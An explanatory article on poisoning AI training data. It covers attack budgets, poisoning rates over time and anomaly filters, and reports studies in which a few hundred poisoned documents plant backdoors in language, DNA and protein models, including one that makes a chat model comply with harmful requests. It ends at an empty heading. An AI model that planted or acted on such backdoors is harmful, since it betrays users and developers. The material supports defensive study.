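# Data poisoning of training sets: attack budgets, poisoning rates over time and detection by anomaly filters

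## What data poisoning is and how an attack budget is counted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of some of a machine-learning model's training data, the examples it learns from. These might be labelled photographs for an image classifier or, for a large language model, billions of words of text, much of it from the public web. A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has added or altered. The attacker doesn't need to touch the finished model, because the developer unknowingly trains it on the poisoned data. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning contaminated datasets, contrasts poisoning with evasion, where an attacker manipulates the inputs to a finished model without changing the model. Poisoning alters the model, so its effects can last for as long as the model is in use.

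### What attackers want

In an availability attack, also called untargeted or indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the model to perform worse in general. The crudest method is to flip labels, for example by labeling some photographs of cats "dog". In a targeted attack, the attacker wants errors on a few chosen inputs and no visible change anywhere else. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, consider an attack meant to make an image classifier misidentify one particular car from any camera angle.

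A backdoor is behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark on an image or a phrase in a prompt. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary evaluations can miss the backdoor, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

Papers differ in how they classify these attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes availability attacks from "integrity" attacks and counts backdoors among the latter, while *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats a backdoor as a kind of targeted attack. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, make a probably more useful distinction between backdoor and "triggerless" attacks, based on what the attacker still has to do once the model is in service.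 A triggerless attack works on unaltered inputs, whereas a backdoor has no effect until someone gives the model an input containing the trigger.

Papers use "denial of service" for different attacks. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), it means an extreme availability attack, one that keeps the model from fitting its training set at all. Souly and colleagues use it for a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after the trigger but leaves its other output normal.

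Attacks also differ in whether the poisoned samples have wrong labels. In a dirty-label attack they do, so a person checking the data carefully could spot them. In a clean-label attack every poisoned sample is consistent with its label, so a person can't spot them that way.

### How researchers measure success

Attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the model behaves as the attacker intended. These inputs all contain the trigger in a backdoor attack, and are the chosen targets in a targeted attack. Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of untampered test inputs that the model handles correctly. An availability attack's success is measured by how far this accuracy falls.

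For the other two aims, a researcher needs both numbers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes this point about backdoors in particular. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025), for example, accuracy on clean inputs stayed around 0.90 on all three datasets as the share of poisoned samples rose from 0.5% to 10%. Over the same range, attack success on the hate speech dataset rose from 0 to 0.6. A developer who watched only clean accuracy would have had no warning of the attack at either 0.5% or 10%.

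An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test inputs and the baseline. Some targets are much easier to poison than others, so *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) recommends ranking the test samples by difficulty and reporting success on the hardest ones, instead of averaging over a random draw. A baseline is needed because an unpoisoned model makes mistakes too. Chen and colleagues report 54.92% success for their attack when the target's background and lighting vary, against 0% without poisoning, which lets a reader attribute the successes to the poison.

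Souly and colleagues also measured the precision of a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. Alongside attack success, they reported near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model does not switch. Their "clean accuracy" is narrower than the usual measure of that name. It is the share of trigger-free outputs that stay in English, so it does not test the model's general quality. For the gibberish backdoor, they measured perplexity instead of a success rate. Perplexity rises as a text becomes harder for a language model to predict, and they counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

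An overall score can hide how much damage a targeted attack does. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) took a classifier that separates harmful from harmless variants of a gene and flipped training labels only for variants in one region. They measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful variant above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. With every label in the region flipped, AUROC there fell from 0.849 to 0.415, worse than guessing. In an unpoisoned region, it fell from 0.849 to 0.791. Over the whole gene, it fell from 0.886 to 0.661, a drop that an evaluator might attribute to noisy data.

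### The units of a budget

A poison budget is the most poison an attacker can place. The simplest unit is the number of poisoned samples. It is often the natural unit for an attacker, because the work of planting text on the web grows with the number of pages. But a count doesn't measure how much clean data surrounds the poison or how long each sample is. It also doesn't measure how effective each sample is, and neither does any other unit.

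The most common alternative is to state the budget as a share of the training set. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026) follows the usual convention for image classifiers, in which the attacker alters a randomly chosen fraction ρ of the *n* training samples. This fraction, called the poisoning rate, makes experiments on datasets of different sizes look comparable but hides how much material the attacker must produce. *SAGE* cites a finding that someone could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection such as LAION-400M by buying expired web domains. In a collection of 400 million images, that is 40,000 images.

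For language models, many researchers measure poison in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes as single units. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) set their poisoning rate this way in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They inserted whole poisoned sequences into the clean text until the next one would have exceeded a token allowance, so the true rate could differ slightly from the nominal one. Unlike a share of documents, a share of tokens accounts for length, but it doesn't show how many separate times the poison appears. One document of 100,000 tokens would count as the same share as a hundred documents of 1,000 tokens.

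Theoretical work on defences tends to use a stricter unit. If *D* is the clean training set and *D′* the poisoned one, the symmetric distance between them is

D ⊕ D′ = |(D \ D′) ∪ (D′ \ D)|,

the number of samples that are in one set and missing from the other. Wang and Feizi describe it as the minimum number of insertions and removals that turn *D* into *D′*. The attacker's budget is then a ceiling τ on this distance. Removals count because an attacker may also do damage by making good data disappear. Altering a sample costs two, one removal and one insertion. An attacker who adds 500 new samples therefore spends 500, and one who rewrites 500 existing samples spends 1,000, though both could truthfully report 500 poisoned samples. The distance puts the same price on an insertion and a removal, which is convenient for proofs and not very realistic. Posting a page is easy, while getting somebody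 else's page out of a dataset usually is not.

Clean-label attacks on images also need a limit on how much each sample may change. Chen and colleagues let the attacker modify at most *k* samples, usually about 1% of the training set, and require that the alteration δ to each satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The L-infinity norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any one pixel value, so with a small ε a person should see no difference. The bound does not limit how many pixels change, and it does not restrict label flipping, which changes no pixels. The cap on *k* is still needed because without it the attacker could slightly alter every image in the set.

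All of these units depend on a known limit to how much data an attacker can poison, and Wang and Feizi doubt that this limit is known. An attacker whose posts end up in a web scrape can post more, and where users contribute the data, one person can pose as many users. The defences they survey often tolerate poisoning of no more than 0.1% of the dataset, so slightly more than that may defeat them. Wang and Feizi propose measuring an attack by its timing instead.

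### A rate needs its denominator

The main experiments of Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a backdoor at every model size they tried, show how far a count and a share can drift apart. Their poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the 250 together made

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The largest model, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on about 260 billion tokens, so the 420,000 tokens in the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. The smallest, with 600 million parameters, trained on about 12 billion tokens, and the same documents made up 0.0035%. The poisoning rate was almost 22 times higher for the smallest model, although the attacker's effort was the same.

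A share of the training data can also be converted into a number of documents. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) stated its budgets as 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of the training data. The last column below converts the smallest of these into a number of 1,680-token documents for each of the four model sizes that Souly and colleagues trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents in a 0.001% budget |
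|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model's training set would need about 155,000 poisoned documents. If either the number or the percentage of poisoned documents is held constant across the models, the other changes more than twentyfold, so a reader given only the percentage cannot tell whether the attacker wrote 70 pages or 1,500.

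Sometimes the dose is stated as a share of only part of the training set. In a second experiment, Koilakos and colleagues fine-tuned a DNA model (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset) on 50,000 windows, which are stretches of DNA of fixed length. They targeted a subset of 17,196 windows and stated the dose as a share of that subset. A dose of 5% was 860 windows, or 1.72% of all the windows used in fine-tuning, and a dose of 10% was 1,720 windows, or 3.44%. The backdoor's success rate rose from 11.8% to 76.0% between those two doses. A reader who took "10%" as a share of the whole dataset would overestimate almost threefold the amount of poison behind the 76.0% success rate. The 100% dose came to just over 34% of all the windows. Koilakos and colleagues give both figures, but not all papers do.

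The fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues have the same feature, though less obviously. They taught a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and for each poisoned sample they included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. Half of the harmful requests in every dataset were therefore poisoned, while the poisoned share of the whole dataset depended on how many harmless instructions they mixed in. A hypothetical dataset with 100 poisoned samples, 100 refusals and 9,800 harmless instructions has a poisoning rate of 1% across all samples and 50% among harmful requests. Both rates are correct, and it is not obvious in advance which matters more to what the model learns.

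The poisoning rate counted in documents differs from the rate counted in tokens whenever poisoned documents are longer or shorter than clean ones. Suppose a corpus holds a million clean documents of 840 tokens each, and an attacker adds 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each. The poison is then 0.025% of the documents and 0.05% of the tokens. Padding can instead make the token rate the lower one. Language models train on blocks of fixed length, and if a short poisoned text is alone in a block and the rest is padding, the share of poisoned blocks is higher than the share of poisoned tokens.

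There is one more trap, which is small at low rates and large at high ones. Halder and colleagues kept all the clean text and set the allowance for poison as a fraction ε̂ of the clean tokens. The share of poison in the combined data is then

ε = ε̂ / (1 + ε̂).

When an attacker adds poisoned tokens to a dataset, a budget of 1% of the clean tokens becomes 0.99% of all tokens, which is a negligible difference, but a budget of 50% becomes 33.3%. No conversion is needed when the attacker replaces samples, because the size of the dataset stays the same.

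### What a filter does

An anomaly filter scores training samples by how unusual they are and removes or flags those above a threshold. It runs before training starts, unlike the other defences in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), which limit the influence of poison during training or examine the finished model.

Recall is the share of poisoned samples that a filter flags. A filter that catches 200 of 250 poisoned documents has a recall of 80%, no matter how many clean documents it also flags.

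The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that a filter flags. At a rate of 1%, a developer who filters a corpus of ten million clean documents loses 100,000 of them.

### What the attacker knows and controls

How much an attacker can do with a given budget depends on what else the attacker has. Most work on backdoors assumes little. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, the attacker can alter training data but has no access to the training procedure or the model's design or internals. Souly and colleagues likewise let the attacker modify a fixed number of training examples in any way, but they also require the attack to stay hidden, so the model must keep its normal behaviour and abilities when the trigger is absent.

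Targeted attacks generally assume that the attacker knows more. In Chen and colleagues' standard setting, the attacker knows the target image and the whole dataset the developer will train on, and may or may not know how the training works. That is plausible for a public benchmark but much less so for a company's private mixture of web text.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the data, the architecture, the training settings and the model's parameters at every step, and who can change objective as training proceeds. Hardly anyone outside the developer's staff could be in that position. The assumption makes sense because the paper aims to certify a model, that is, to prove that no attack within the budget can succeed, and a proof against the best-informed attacker also holds against attackers who know less.

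Even that attacker does not control the order of the data, which the paper holds fixed before and after poisoning. Souly and colleagues scattered their 250 documents at random through the training data in their main experiments. Koilakos and colleagues modified the software that feeds data to the model so that each poisoned sample arrived at a step they chose. This let them measure the dose exactly, but an attacker who plants pages on the web cannot choose the order, because it depends on how the developer shuffles the data.

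## Instantaneous and cumulative poisoning rates

A single poisoning rate for a whole training run doesn't show when the model trained on the poisoned samples. If the developer shuffles the data well, this hardly matters, because the poisoned samples are spread fairly evenly. When 250 poisoned documents are placed at random, as in the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, the first half of training will usually contain between 110 and 140 of them. But experimenters often fix the order, and then it helps to distinguish the poison a model is training on now from the poison it has trained on so far.

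### Definitions

Let *T* be the total number of samples a model consumes during training, and *f* the fraction of training completed, which runs from 0 to 1. The instantaneous rate *r*(*f*) is the share of poison in the data that the model is consuming at that point. Over a short stretch d*f* the model consumes *T* d*f* samples, and *r*(*f*) *T* d*f* of them are poisoned. Adding up all the stretches since the start gives the cumulative count, the number of poisoned samples consumed so far:

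P(f) = T ∫₀^f r(u) du.

The cumulative rate is this count divided by all the samples consumed so far:

c(f) = P(f) / (fT).

So *c*(*f*) is the average of *r* since training began, and *c*(1) is the poisoning rate for the whole run, the one that papers normally report. Writing *P* as *fTc* and differentiating gives

r(f) = c(f) + f c′(f),

where *c*′ is the slope of *c*. The instantaneous rate is therefore above the cumulative rate while the cumulative rate is rising and below it while the cumulative rate is falling. A car's speed and its average speed since departure are related in the same way.

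Two runs can have the same final cumulative rate but different rates until then. Suppose each consumes 10,000 samples, 55 of them poisoned. In run A, the number of poisoned samples in each successive block of 1,000 falls from 10 to 1 in steps of one, and in run B it rises from 1 to 10. The cumulative rate is 1.0% in A and 0.1% in B after 1,000 samples, 0.8% and 0.3% after 5,000, and 0.6% and 0.5% after 9,000. Both reach 0.55% only at the end, when B's instantaneous rate is ten times A's. If the two runs used the same 10,000 samples in a different order, nobody could tell them apart by inspecting the finished dataset.

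In practice *r* is always an average over some stretch of data, since a model trains on data in batches and updates its parameters once per batch. A batch that is 50% poison followed by four clean batches has the same average rate as five batches at 10% each, but the model makes one update on poisoned data in the first case and five in the second. In one set of experiments, Souly and colleagues separately varied how many batches contained poison and how much poison each of those batches contained.

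### Four schedules

A schedule is the rule that determines where poisoned samples appear in the training stream. Suppose a run of *T* samples must include *N* poisoned ones.

A uniform schedule keeps the instantaneous rate constant:

r(f) = N/T,  P(f) = Nf,  c(f) = N/T.

The two rates are equal throughout, so one number is enough to describe both.

In a ramp schedule the instantaneous rate rises in proportion to training progress, so *r*(*f*) = *kf* for some constant *k*. Integrating gives *P*(*f*) = *kTf*²/2. All *N* samples must have arrived when *f* = 1, which makes *k* equal to 2*N*/*T*, and so

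r(f) = 2Nf/T,  P(f) = Nf²,  c(f) = Nf/T.

The instantaneous rate is exactly twice the cumulative rate at every point. Halfway through training, only a quarter of the poison has arrived.

A burst puts all the poison into one short stretch. If the stretch begins at *a* and lasts for a fraction *w* of training, then during the burst

r(f) = N/(wT),  P(f) = N(f − a)/w,  c(f) = N(f − a)/(wfT),

and outside it *r* is zero. Once the burst is over, the cumulative rate is *N*/(*fT*), which falls as clean data dilutes the poison. The stretch can't be shorter than *N*/*T*, because at that length everything in it is poison.

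In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used schedules of this kind with harmless text, though their insertion periods were rather long for bursts. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data to study memorization in language models. For six models with one billion parameters each, they confined the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. The inserted text made up about 0.08% of the 100 billion training tokens, so the instantaneous rate is 0.32% when all of it falls within one quarter. If that is the first quarter, the cumulative rate starts at 0.32% and falls to 0.08% by the end of the run. If it is the last, the cumulative rate stays at zero for three quarters of training and then rises to 0.08%.

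A piecewise-linear schedule is the most flexible. The experimenter chooses a few points, called knots, each of which pairs a fraction of training with the cumulative count that should have arrived by then, and joins them with straight lines. Between the knots (*f*₁, *P*₁) and (*f*₂, *P*₂),

P(f) = P₁ + (P₂ − P₁)(f − f₁)/(f₂ − f₁),

r(f) = (P₂ − P₁) / (T(f₂ − f₁)),

and *c*(*f*) is *P*(*f*)/(*fT*) as always. The name describes the count. The instantaneous rate is a staircase, constant between knots and jumping at each one. Koilakos and colleagues used such a schedule for the larger of the two DNA models they pre-trained, with a gentle start, a steeper middle and a controlled approach to a final cumulative rate of 2%.

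The table below compares the four schedules for 1,600 poisoned samples in a run of 1.6 million, so the final cumulative rate is 0.1% in every row. The burst lasts from 40% to 50% of training. The piecewise-linear schedule changes its poisoning rate at 50% of training, after a total of 160 poisoned samples, and again at 80%, after a total of 1,120.

| Schedule | Count at 25% | Count at 50% | Count at 75% | Cumulative rate at 50% | Cumulative rate at 75% | Instantaneous rate at 75% | Highest instantaneous rate |
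|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ramp | 100 | 400 | 900 | 0.05% | 0.075% | 0.15% | 0.2% |
| Burst | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.2% | 0.133% | 0% | 1% |
| Piecewise-linear | 80 | 160 | 960 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At 75% of training, the burst has the highest cumulative rate of the four but an instantaneous rate of zero, so a filter that checked only the data arriving then would have no poisoned data to detect.

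### Where each sample goes on a ramp

The curve *P*(*f*) = *Nf*² is smooth, but poisoned samples arrive one at a time. To place sample number *j*, the experimenter solves the equation for *f*, which gives *f* = √(*P*/*N*), and then has to decide what value of *P* to put in. When sample *j* arrives, the real count jumps from *j* − 1 to *j*. Taking the midpoint of the jump gives

f_j = √((j − ½)/N).

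With this rule, the actual count is always *Nf*² rounded to the nearest whole number, so it is never more than half a sample from the curve. Multiplying *f_j* by *T* gives the sample's position in the stream.

In their DNA experiments, Koilakos and colleagues used √(*j*/*N*) instead. The actual number of poisoned samples then lags the curve by up to one, and the last poisoned sample falls at the very end of training. The choice makes little difference after the first few samples.

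### A published ramp

The midpoint rule comes from *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval* (Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping group. The group pre-trained two protein models of about 300 million parameters on 12 billion tokens each. The tokens came in blocks of 1,024, so a run had about 11.72 million blocks. In the ramped runs, poisoned blocks replaced 11,723 clean ones, which kept the length of the run the same.

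The first poisoned block arrives √(0.5/11,723) = 0.0065, or 0.65%, of the way through training. The fifth arrives at 2.0% and the hundredth at √(99.5/11,723) = 0.092, or 9.2%. Half of the poison has arrived when *f*² = ½, or *f* = 0.707, so the other half arrives in the final 29% of training. The cumulative rate ends at 0.1% and the instantaneous rate at 0.2%. With 768 blocks per batch, there is about one poisoned block every 65 batches at 1% of training, and about three every two batches by the end.

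These rates are shares of blocks. Only 637 to 749 of the 1,024 tokens in each poisoned block were in use, and the rest were padding, so the poisoning rate measured in tokens was roughly two thirds as high.

The poisoning rate also depends on how repeated data is counted. The 12 billion tokens amounted to about 2.4 passes over the clean training data, whereas each poisoned block appeared only once. The number of poisoned blocks was about 0.24% of the number of distinct clean blocks, which was roughly 4.9 million. In an ordinary run over a poisoned database, the poisoned records would repeat along with the clean ones, so about 4,900 of them would be enough for 11,723 exposures. The cumulative count in such a run includes repeat exposures, so it can exceed the number of samples the attacker made.

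### Why experimenters use ramps

A dose-response curve plots an effect, here usually attack success, against the amount of poison. The obvious way to draw one is to train a separate model at each dose, but pre-training is expensive. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models for their main experiments but covered only three poison counts.

A ramped run passes through every dose from zero to the full budget. The experimenter saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, whenever the cumulative count reaches a chosen milestone, and tests each checkpoint afterwards. In the protein study, Koilakos and colleagues reported attack success at 19 counts for each ramped run, from 10 to 11,723 poisoned blocks. They had 12 combinations of model, trigger and intended output, so training a separate model at each dose would have taken 228 runs instead of 12.

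A uniform run with many checkpoints also covers a range of poison counts, but its poisoning rate never changes, and it passes the low counts very early. If the same 11,723 blocks were evenly spaced, the hundredth would arrive after 0.85% of training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model, was still warming up then, and the model could do very little. The ramp delays the hundredth block until 9.2% of training, when testing the model's behaviour is more informative.

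The group also trained clean models and saved them at the same token counts as the poisoned ones. Comparing each poisoned checkpoint with its clean counterpart shows whether ordinary performance suffered, but not whether a model is easier to poison at that stage than at an earlier one.

### What a ramp cannot separate

When an experiment ramps up the poisoning rate during training, the cumulative count of poisoned samples, the cumulative rate and the instantaneous rate all rise together, and the model has also trained for longer. If a backdoor appears at some checkpoint, any of these could be the cause.

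In the protein study's ramped runs, the thousandth poisoned block arrived after 3.51 billion tokens, when the cumulative rate was 0.029% and the instantaneous rate was 0.058%. The study's uniform runs held a rate of 1%, with 117,629 poisoned blocks in all, and reached a thousand after about 0.1 billion tokens. At an equal count, the ramped model had therefore seen about 35 times as much data, with the poison far more diluted. The ramped runs acquired the backdoor at much lower counts than the uniform runs, so the count can't be the whole explanation. Because the budgets also differed tenfold, the comparison doesn't show which other factors mattered.

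Recency is one candidate. Because *P*(*f*) is proportional to *f*², half of the poison seen by any checkpoint on a ramp arrived in the last 29% of the training up to that checkpoint, compared with the last 50% under a uniform schedule. Every checkpoint on a ramp therefore tests fairly fresh poison, with little clean training after it. Koilakos and colleagues acknowledge this about their DNA experiments and describe the smallest effective doses they found as lower bounds, since a uniform or front-loaded schedule might require higher doses. Reporting the dose as a cumulative rate also understates the current poisoning rate. In their smaller DNA model, whose schedule was a true ramp, 0.7% of incoming samples were poisoned when the cumulative rate was 0.35%.

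The learning rate also changes, probably in the opposite direction. In the protein runs, it followed a cosine decay after the warm-up and had fallen to about 28% of its peak by the time the model had seen half of the poison. Later poisoned blocks therefore produced smaller updates, which should have weakened their effect.

Titration trials in medicine, in which each patient's dose goes up over time, have the same problem. The FDA's *Dose-Response Information to Support Drug Registration* (1994), a guideline for drug companies, warns that patients often improve on their own over time, which is hard to distinguish from a response to a higher dose or to the cumulative dose. Such trials often led to recommended doses well above what patients needed, for example of diuretics for high blood pressure. Where an effect is delayed or persistent, the guideline usually calls for parallel groups, each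 on its own fixed dose. A backdoor can persist after the poisoning stops, so the closest equivalent is separate training runs, each with a different constant poisoning rate.

Even parallel runs leave some causes entangled. Rearranging the definition of the cumulative rate gives

P(f) = c(f) × fT,

so fixing any two of the count, the cumulative rate and the amount of data consumed also fixes the third. Runs of equal length at different rates must differ in count, and runs with equal counts at different rates must differ in length. Halder and colleagues fitted separate curves of damage against poisoning rate at several checkpoints, and both the slope and the intercept changed as training went on. The rate alone therefore doesn't determine the damage. But at a given rate a later checkpoint has also consumed more poison, so the curves don't isolate the stage of training either.

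Other designs do better by keeping the stage of training nearly constant. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from a checkpoint halfway through its original run, after 71,000 batches, and continued for 300 steps at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. They compared the runs at equal numbers of poisoned examples. The runs with lower rates had seen more clean data since the restart, but the difference was at most 300 steps, which is tiny compared with the 71,000 before the restart.

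Wei and colleagues obtained a dose-response curve from a single run without any ramp. They randomly assigned each inserted text a number of copies, from 0 to 256, and spread the copies through training, so a text with 256 copies was no more likely to appear late than a text with one. This works for memorization because each text is a separate small experiment. The group checked with three further models that different kinds of inserted text barely interfered with each other. The method is harder to use with a backdoor because a run with one trigger has only one final count.

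To isolate the effect of timing, *Unmasking the Secret Code (2026)* used canaries, which are harmless made-up strings inserted to test whether a model memorizes them. The experiment placed the same eight appearances of a canary in an early, middle or late position, with the same spacing between them. The synthetic email tests also kept the learning rate constant, so larger or smaller updates could not explain a difference between early and late placement.

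## How many poisoned samples a backdoor needs

Until late 2025, most work on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it. If backdoors need a fixed percentage, larger models are harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker has to write more poisoned samples. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024) showed that controlling 0.1% of the training data was enough to plant several kinds of backdoor. But Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so their results are consistent with backdoors needing either a fixed percentage or a fixed number of poisoned samples.

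### Seventy-two pretraining runs

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues separated the two rules by holding the count fixed while the dataset grew. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on the standard 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the amount that makes the best use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset, with between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran each of the resulting 24 set-ups with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

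The group used the gibberish backdoor because it could measure the effect at any point in pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study because it shows only after later training has taught the model to refuse such requests. To test a checkpoint, the group had the model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, then compared the average perplexity of the continuations.

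With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, above the success threshold of 50. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model, but this made no visible difference to the attack. Checkpoints from midway through training also showed that models of different sizes acquired the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with 500.

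The experiments don't fully establish that the required number of poisoned documents is constant. They tested only three counts, so one model could need 110 documents and another 240, and the attack would still fail on both at 100 and succeed on both at 250. The checkpoints reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it. The model and the dataset also grew together, so a larger model's greater ability to learn might have made up for the dilution of the poisoned documents. Runs with half and double the data checked for this by varying the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping model size fixed. The attack worked about equally well throughout, but fourfold is a much narrower range than in the main comparison.

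### Other rates and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues trained the language-switching backdoor into a half-trained model from Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints, by poisoning the training data at rates from 0.1% to 5%. After equal numbers of poisoned samples, the attack succeeded about equally often at every rate, except that the model needed more poisoned samples when individual batches contained a high proportion of them. A run of 300 batches with 1,024 samples each contains about 300 poisoned samples at the lowest rate and about 15,000 at the highest, so the full range of rates can be compared only over the first 300 poisoned samples.

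Fine-tuning takes little compute, so the group could test a wider range of dataset sizes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to test the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. They shuffled the poisoned samples into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples and ran each setting five times. A hundredfold increase in clean data had little effect on attack success. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. It needed more poisoned samples than Llama did, but people outside OpenAI can't tell why because the company doesn't publish how the service trains its models.

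The success rate of the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. That range is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

Souly and colleagues also searched automatically for simple formulas that fit these results. For the GPT-3.5-turbo runs, with *N* poisoned samples in a dataset of *n*, the attack success rate *A* was approximately

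A = (2/n)^(0.9^N).

Solving for the number of poisoned samples gives

N = ln( ln(n/2) / ln(1/A) ) / ln(1/0.9).

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 32 samples when *n* is 1,000 and about 37 when *n* is 100,000. Both figures are below the 50 to 90 samples at which the group reported success, so the rounded formula predicts the absolute number poorly. But it does show that the requirement depends only weakly on dataset size. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*, so the hundredfold larger dataset adds about five samples. The best formula for the Pythia runs did not include dataset size. The group warns that many other formulas fit nearly as well and that a slightly different set of runs could have produced a different best formula.

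The number of poisoned samples a backdoor needs changes little with the amount of clean data, but it does depend on the learning rate. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning-rate multiplier of GPT-3.5-turbo from 1 to 16 on datasets of 1,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. A hundredfold change in clean data had a much smaller effect. The developer chooses the learning rate, and an outside attacker would not normally know it.

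### Why a count could matter more than a share

One likely explanation is that clean data rarely says anything about the trigger. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model learns what follows a trigger by counting. The trigger appears in *N* poisoned samples, always followed by the attacker's output, and in *M* clean samples, always followed by something else. The model then produces the attacker's output with probability

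N / (N + M).

If the trigger never occurs in clean text, *M* is zero and the probability is 1, no matter how many billions of clean tokens surround the poison. If the trigger occurs naturally in a fraction *q* of the *T* clean samples, then *M* = *qT*, and dividing through by *T* gives

r / (r + q),

where *r* is the number of poisoned samples per clean sample. Now only the rate matters, because every addition to the dataset brings more clean evidence about the trigger. The same learner therefore follows the count rule for an artificial trigger and the share rule for a common one. Real networks learn by many small updates instead of counting, which is presumably why 100 documents were too few even though nothing in the clean text contradicted them.

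The other common explanation is that larger models learn from fewer examples, which Souly and colleagues suggest might offset dilution. The number of poisoned samples needed would then have stayed level between 600 million and 13 billion parameters because the two effects happened to cancel. But that can't explain why the number of poisoned samples still determined the outcome in runs where the model stayed the same and only the amount of clean data changed. The rarity of the trigger probably explains more of the result, and model size may add to it.

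### A trigger that never took hold

A failed DNA backdoor in a study by Koilakos and colleagues provides a test of the rarity explanation. They used three triggers to poison an 800-million-parameter model that reads DNA in six-letter tokens. Two of the backdoors passed 80% activation, at cumulative rates of about 0.55% and 0.80%. The third did not rise above the noise at any cumulative rate up to 2%.

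The group traced the failure to the last token of the trigger, which is the third most common token in the whole training set. The model saw it about 31 million times in natural DNA and about 27,000 times in poisoned samples. They defined an exposure ratio,

ρ = poisoned exposures / natural occurrences of the trigger's last token,

and obtained 0.00087 for the trigger that failed, against 0.0039 and 0.0045 for the two that worked. So the failure went with the lowest ratio, as the rarity explanation predicts. It also shows that a large count guarantees nothing, since 27,000 poisoned exposures achieved less here than 250 documents did in a language model.

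The ratio can't fully explain the backdoors. Under the counting rule above, a ratio of 0.0045 would give the attacker's output a probability of about 0.45%. In the poisoned model, the median probability of that output's first token was 99.9% for one working trigger and 99.8% for the other. For the failed trigger it was 0.21%, barely above the clean model's 0.14%. The models with working backdoors must have been using more of the trigger than its last token. The failed trigger's full two-token string was also as rare as it could be, because the group had removed every natural occurrence of it from the training data.

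To find which tokens mattered, Koilakos and colleagues replaced the trigger tokens one at a time in a clean model and measured how much its next-token prediction changed. For the failed trigger, replacing the last token changed the prediction 2.8 times as much as replacing the one before it. The model therefore treated the trigger mostly as its last token, which is very common, and the evidence about that token in natural text outweighed the poison. All three tokens of one working trigger contributed substantially, while the influence in the other was spread over four tokens and peaked before the last.

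This account is plausible, but it rests on one failure among three triggers, and the trigger that failed was also the shortest. It also needs adjusting, because a nearly identical trigger worked in the group's smaller DNA model, which reads one letter per token. That trigger reached 92% activation by a cumulative rate of 0.76%. Any single letter is far more common than any six-letter token, so the exposure ratio for the last token must have been even lower. A trigger's success seems to depend on how common the whole stretch of context the model relies on is, which neither an attacker nor a defender can easily work out before training.

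### What theory predicts

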